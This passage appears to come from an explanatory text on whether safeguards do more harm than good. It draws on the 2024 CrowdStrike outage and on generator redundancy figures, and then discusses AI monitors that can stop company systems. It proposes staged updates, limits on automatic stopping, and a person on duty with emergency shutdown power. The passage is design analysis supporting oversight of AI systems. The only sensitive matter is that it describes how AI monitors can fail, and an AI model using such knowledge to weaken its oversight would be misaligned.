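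Something similar to the loose plate happened in software in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The program was meant to protect the computers, but because so many of them ran it, one mistake became a common cause of failure.

These cases show that new safeguards need the same scrutiny as old ones, but they don't show that safeguards usually do more harm than good. In the generator example, the portable generator prevents about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ power losses a year, so it would have to cause that many new ones to cancel its benefit. The identical generator prevents only 4 × 10⁻⁵, so about one-twentieth as many new losses would cancel its benefit. The objection is therefore strongest against adding identical equipment. Portable equipment also stays disconnected until a crew needs it, so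 it has few chances to disturb normal operation, although a second type of machine needs its own spare parts and training.

AI monitors are harder to keep separate from the systems they watch, because they have to observe those systems as they run. One bad update to a monitor that can automatically stop every system at a company could cause a CrowdStrike-style failure. The company can try each update on a small share of its systems first and limit how many systems the monitor may stop by itself. The company may need to stop all of them at once in an emergency, so someone on duty should have that power.
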